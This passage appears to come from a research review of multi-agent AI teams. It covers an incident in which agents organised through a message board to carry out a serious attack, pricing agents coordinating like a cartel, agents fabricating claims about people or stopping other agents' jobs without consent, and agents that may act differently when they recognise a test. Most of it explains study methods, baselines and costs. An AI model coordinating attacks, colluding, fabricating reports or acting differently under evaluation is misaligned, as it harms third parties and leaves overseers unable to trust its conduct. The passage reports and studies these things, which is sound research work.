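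A common aim probably made the biggest difference. When users share a budget, somebody has to decide whose job to drop, but the agents in the incident were all trying to pass the same kind of test, and one agent's discovery could help the rest without setting it back. Those that made sacrifices often had little to lose, because recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets. According to one researcher, the agents had also received some training in collaboration, but the investigators didn't examine its effect.

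A common aim isn't enough, since Anthropic's game-building swarms also had one and still produced bad games. Much of the work in the incident could be divided, which also helped. Many agents could try different approaches at once, and if one failed, the others could carry on. Anthropic's search for security holes had the same advantage. Some of the agents' conflicts arose when they had to share infrastructure, where one agent's change could ruin another's work.

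Price-fixing is even easier to coordinate. Sellers are rivals, but they all gain from high prices, and each can check whether the others are keeping to the arrangement by looking at a single number, the price. The competing researchers in the shared-budget test had a harder task because they had to compare the value of many different jobs.

Running for a long time gave the agents in the incident a chance to develop their rules. Some had budgets large enough for many days of work. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox received no messages in it. Another apparently invented the idea independently about five hours later, and roughly eight hours after that, yet another agent copied it and eventually had 124 entries in its mailbox. But extra time doesn't help if agents stop trying, and in the shared-budget test many stopped long before the end of the night.

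The large number of agents also made it more likely that one would take charge. Suppose one agent in 500 would start assigning work to others, independently of what the rest do. A team of 16 would have a 3% chance of including such an agent, while a group of 1,200 would have a 91% chance. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most 6% of them joined the message board. Many of the rest may never have found it, so their absence doesn't show they would have refused to join.

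People investigated this group because it carried out a serious attack. If other groups of agents found each other and achieved nothing, there would have been little reason to report on them. The incident shows that agents can organise on this scale under some conditions, but not that they usually do. It also doesn't show how efficiently they worked. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time, but nobody has tested one agent with the same total budget.

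## How are these failures studied, and how far can the results be trusted?

Each way of studying agent teams limits control or realism to some degree. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read what the agents wrote, but they couldn't rerun that week without the message board. Researchers can make such changes in laboratory experiments, but only with tasks that are practical to repeat many times.

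### Eight methods

| Method and example | What researchers control | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model: Holmstrom on hidden effort | Every assumption | What follows from the assumptions | Whether real agents fit them |
| Stylised game: *CoopEval* | Payoffs, partners and information | Which incentives change agents' choices | What agents do when payoffs are unclear |
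| Simulated workplace: Shen and colleagues' consultancy | Tasks, roles and tools | How a whole job goes wrong | How often this happens in real firms |
| Controlled comparison: Mieczkowski and colleagues' coding teams | Task, model and arrangement | The effect of changing one of them | The effect on very different tasks |
| Annotated transcripts: MAST | The labels | Which kinds of failure occur | What caused them |
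| Live trial: *Agents of Chaos* | The set-up, but not what people try | That a failure is possible | How likely it is |
| Incident investigation: Wijk and colleagues | Which records to examine | How one event unfolded | What would have prevented it |
| Public deployment: Ming Li's study of Moltbook | Which data to collect | How thousands of agents behave | Which actions their owners requested |

Combining methods can fill some of these gaps. Paliskara and colleagues couldn't tell from logs alone whether unread messages caused the bad group orders, because a careless agent might overlook both messages and requests. They therefore also tested what happened when they blocked orders until agents had read their messages.

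MAST's annotators agreed closely on how to label failures, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). But people can agree on a label that misdescribes the cause, as Ishfaq and Melo found when they re-examined the runs. Later papers can also misstate what a study measured. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite MAST as showing that multi-agent systems fail "in production" 41% to 87% of the time. Yet they describe its runs as coding, mathematics and general-purpose tasks in seven frameworks, so these rates don't measure how often deployed systems fail.

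### How hard is it to plan together?

Computer scientists can study how hard coordination would be even for perfectly rational agents using a mathematical model called the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In this model, several agents act in a world whose next state depends on its current state, their actions and chance. Each agent sees only part of the world and must choose its actions using only its own observations. All the agents receive the same score.

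Suppose two agents look after the rowing club's website. At each step, each agent either restarts its component or leaves it alone, then reads a log that shows either an error or no error. Both want to keep the site running. A complete plan specifies what each agent will do after every sequence of log entries it might see. For three steps, that means one decision at the first step, two at the second and four at the third, so each agent has $2^7 = 128$ possible plans. The best plan for one agent depends on the other's, so there are $128^2 = 16{,}384$ pairs to consider. For $T$ steps, the number of pairs is

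$$2^{2(2^T-1)}.$$

With five steps, this is about 4.6 billion billion. With ten, it has 616 digits.

An algorithm doesn't have to examine every pair, but its speed is still limited. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that, even with two agents, no algorithm can find the best plan for every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. If the agents could share all their observations instantly and freely, they could plan as one agent. Planning as one agent is also hard in the worst case, but computer scientists believe it is easier.

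The result applies to any planner, however intelligent, and helps explain why researchers usually know the best achievable outcome only for tasks they designed themselves. Real teams may still coordinate well, because many jobs divide into nearly independent parts and a simple rule can solve others, as the seating rule did in the fork puzzle. A team can also do useful work without proof that its plan is the best. The theory leaves out some practical difficulties, since it assumes that the planner knows how likely each outcome is and doesn't cover users with conflicting aims.

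### Did the lone agent get a fair chance?

A team of five produces at least five answers, but researchers often compare it with a lone agent that gives only one. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies to see how much this matters. Teams had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons. In 53 of these, the team no longer did better once the lone agent could answer several times and combine the results, for example by taking the most common answer. Some of those 53 wins may have been due to chance and would have disappeared in any repeat.

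A debate experiment by Choi and colleagues (2025), which the audit includes, is a clearer case. A debate among five agents was less accurate than a vote on their first answers, taken before they debated, even though the debate used more computation. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the vote was right 74.7% of the time, the debate 71.5%, and a single answer 67.0%. Comparing the debate only with a single answer would therefore make it seem to have helped.

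Even five answers may be too few for a fair comparison, because debaters also have to read each other's messages. Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, each reading the others' latest messages, and $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt (the rest being the question). The debate then uses as many tokens as

$$KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate attempts. With five agents, two rounds and $r = 0.5$, that is 20.

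Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that researchers might try to equalise: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts and tool use. Researchers can rarely match all six, so the audit credits a team with an advantage only if it outperforms a lone agent that used at least as much of the chosen resources.

Studies with "equal budgets" can therefore disagree because they equalised different things. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, fixed the number of thinking tokens, while Kim and colleagues also matched the maximum number of steps. Tran and Kiela also found problems with the controls that developers provide for setting thinking budgets, particularly for Gemini 2.5. These problems could make teams look better than they were. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say in one part of their paper that the token budget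 per question is constant, and in another that it depends on how each team is arranged.

Voting can serve as a baseline for multiple-choice questions, but when five agents each write a program, there may be no majority because the programs can all differ. For open-ended work, *PACE* recommends comparing the team with one model call that reads several independent attempts and chooses or combines them.

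Researchers may also need a placebo, such as messages whose content doesn't match the task. In a hidden-profile test in *PACE*, where agents had different facts, debate did better than a vote with a smaller budget, but worse than the placebo and worse than guessing among the four options. Without the last two comparisons, the test would have looked like evidence that sharing facts helped.

### The model, the harness and the prompt

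An experiment on agents always tests a model and a harness together. Shekkizhar and colleagues list Claude models in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex and Grok in Cursor. If Claude and GPT teams then behave differently, either the model or the harness could be the cause. Researchers would have to run each model in each harness to separate the two effects.

The clinic test by Paliskara and colleagues shows how much a harness rule can affect results. The harness permanently retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. With GPT-5.6 Terra, this happened in 118 of the 120 episodes in which agents couldn't message each other. In the episodes with scattered facts, 75 calls then went unanswered, including calls from at least 63 urgent patients. None of these patients got an appointment in time. The model stopped replying, but a harness that restarted it might have saved some of the appointments.

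GPT-4o's contrasting results in two public goods experiments suggest that prompts may matter just as much. Kim and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, which prevents researchers from favouring one model by tuning its instructions. But the shared wording may still suit some models or arrangements better than others. Repeating an experiment with several versions of the prompt would show how much the result depends on the wording.

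### Judges, scripted peers and missing people

Researchers often use models to label transcripts because there is too much text for people to read. Paliskara and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 look for fabricated claims about people in the group-order test. It found at least one such claim in 58% of the Opus 5 teams' episodes and 53% of the Sonnet 5 teams'. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether agents had consented before other agents stopped their jobs. The researchers didn't compare either set of labels with human judgements.

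Counting episodes with at least one fabrication can magnify a judge's small errors. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of honest messages, and its mistakes were independent, then in episodes of 50 messages it would wrongly flag 39% of the honest ones. The study's main scores don't have this problem, because software calculated them from the logs. But logs can be incomplete. Shekkizhar and colleagues warn that if a log omits an action, an agent that truthfully reports the action can appear to have invented it. They therefore compare the log, the finished work and the agent's messages. This comparison can also show that a team produced the right document but leaked confidential information along the way.

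Scripted peers make experiments cheaper and easier to control. Hussain and Nielbo could show every model the same wrong answers, which live agents wouldn't have given reliably. But scripted peers can't be persuaded or ask for evidence, so these experiments measure how a model reacts to a message, not how a conversation would end.

Models may also act differently if they recognise a test. Shekkizhar and colleagues had software search their transcripts for references to being evaluated, but this can't find agents that noticed the test and didn't mention it. It is also hard to know which way this would bias the results, since an agent might behave better because it expects someone to check, or take more risks because it believes nothing is real.

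Without a human comparison, a failure may look specific to AI even if people would fail too. Li and colleagues also tested groups of people on three of their hidden-profile tasks. Paliskara and colleagues tested no human teams, so their results don't show whether four people would have coordinated better.

Striking results are also more likely to reach the public. If 20 laboratories each tested an effect that didn't exist, with a 5% chance of a false positive, there would be a 64% chance that at least one appeared to find it, and readers might hear only about that one. Writing down predictions in advance makes it harder to hide the ones that fail. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov made five predictions about how their arrangements would differ, and reported that two were wrong.

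### How one result changed between versions

An early version of the paper by Kim and colleagues reported 180 configurations on four benchmarks. A later version added two benchmarks, bringing the total to 260 configurations. It would have been 270, but Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 before the researchers could test it on the new benchmarks.

| Result | 180 configurations | 260 configurations |
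|---|---|---|
| Cross-validated R² | 0.524 | 0.373 |
| Size of the negative link between team efficiency and number of tools | 0.267 | 0.096 |
| Size of the falling returns to teams as lone agents improve | 0.404 | 0.236 |
| Accuracy in picking the best arrangement | 87% | 87% |

The middle two rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers measured both effects relative to the spread of their data, and that spread changed. But the relationships clearly looked weaker when the study included more kinds of work.

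R² measures how much of the variation in success rates a model explains. "Cross-validated" means that the researchers tested it on configurations they hadn't used to fit it. An R² of 0.373 leaves a typical error of

$$\sqrt{1-0.373} \approx 0.79$$

times the error from always guessing the average. If success rates typically varied by 20 percentage points around their average, the model's predictions would typically be off by about 16. That might be enough to separate very easy work from very hard work, but not to tell whether a team would score 50% or 60%.

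Measuring coordination adds little to this predictive power. A regression using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents had an R² of 0.360. Adding all the coordination measures and their interactions raised it by just 0.013, while the full regression's R² varied by 0.170 between parts of the data. Each coordination measure also had just one value per arrangement, which the researchers applied to every benchmark. The regression therefore can't reliably separate the effect of, say, duplicated work from the effects of other differences between arrangements.

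The test configurations also came from the same six benchmarks as the others. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, they had difficulty predicting its success rates. The model has no label for each benchmark, but each has a different number of tools, which could identify it. The 87% is therefore good evidence that the model can choose an arrangement for another configuration on one of these benchmarks, but weak evidence that it can do so for a new kind of work.

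### What it would cost to test a network that lasts

Most team experiments end after one task, or after a simulated night or morning. To test persistence, researchers could set up 40 copies of a small company's network and give each one new work every day for a month. Agents in half the networks would keep their memories, while the harness would erase the other agents' memories every night. Partway through, the researchers would replace an agent, withdraw a permission and make an old note false. They would also need networks with the same total budget run by a single coordinator. Software would score the work, and people who didn't know which network they were reading would check a sample of the labels.

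The experiment needs many networks because agents in the same network influence each other, so even a thousand agents in one network count as a single result.

Even short tests can take a lot of tokens and time. According to Paliskara and colleagues, running each of MAMUBench's 74 scenarios once in every formation takes about 5.4 billion tokens, and 370 hours if the runs are done one after another. Repeating this 20 times, their usual number of repeats, would take 108 billion tokens and more than 300 days. Running episodes in parallel would save time but not tokens. The resulting margins of error would apply only to those scenarios, not to how teams would do on new ones.

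One run of the 74 scenarios with Opus 5 peer-to-peer teams uses 3.4 billion tokens, or about 46 million per episode. If each day of the month-long experiment used as many tokens as one episode, 40 networks would use 55 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that is $55,000. Testing five models in three harnesses would cost about $830,000, before adding any coordinators. Agents with a month of notes to read might also use more tokens each day.

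Forty networks might not be enough either. Suppose scores typically vary by 15 percentage points between networks with the same set-up. With 20 networks in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points. To detect a difference of 5 points, they would need about 141 networks in each group, at seven times the cost. Developers might also have replaced the models by the time the results were published.

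Researchers can save money by copying a network just before an important decision and rerunning only what follows, with one thing changed. Fish and colleagues did something similar when they replaced pricing agents' written reasoning partway through a run. Partial reruns work well for studying immediate effects, such as whether an agent acts on an outdated note. To study effects that build up slowly, such as a reputation or a shared habit, researchers still have to run the network for the full month.
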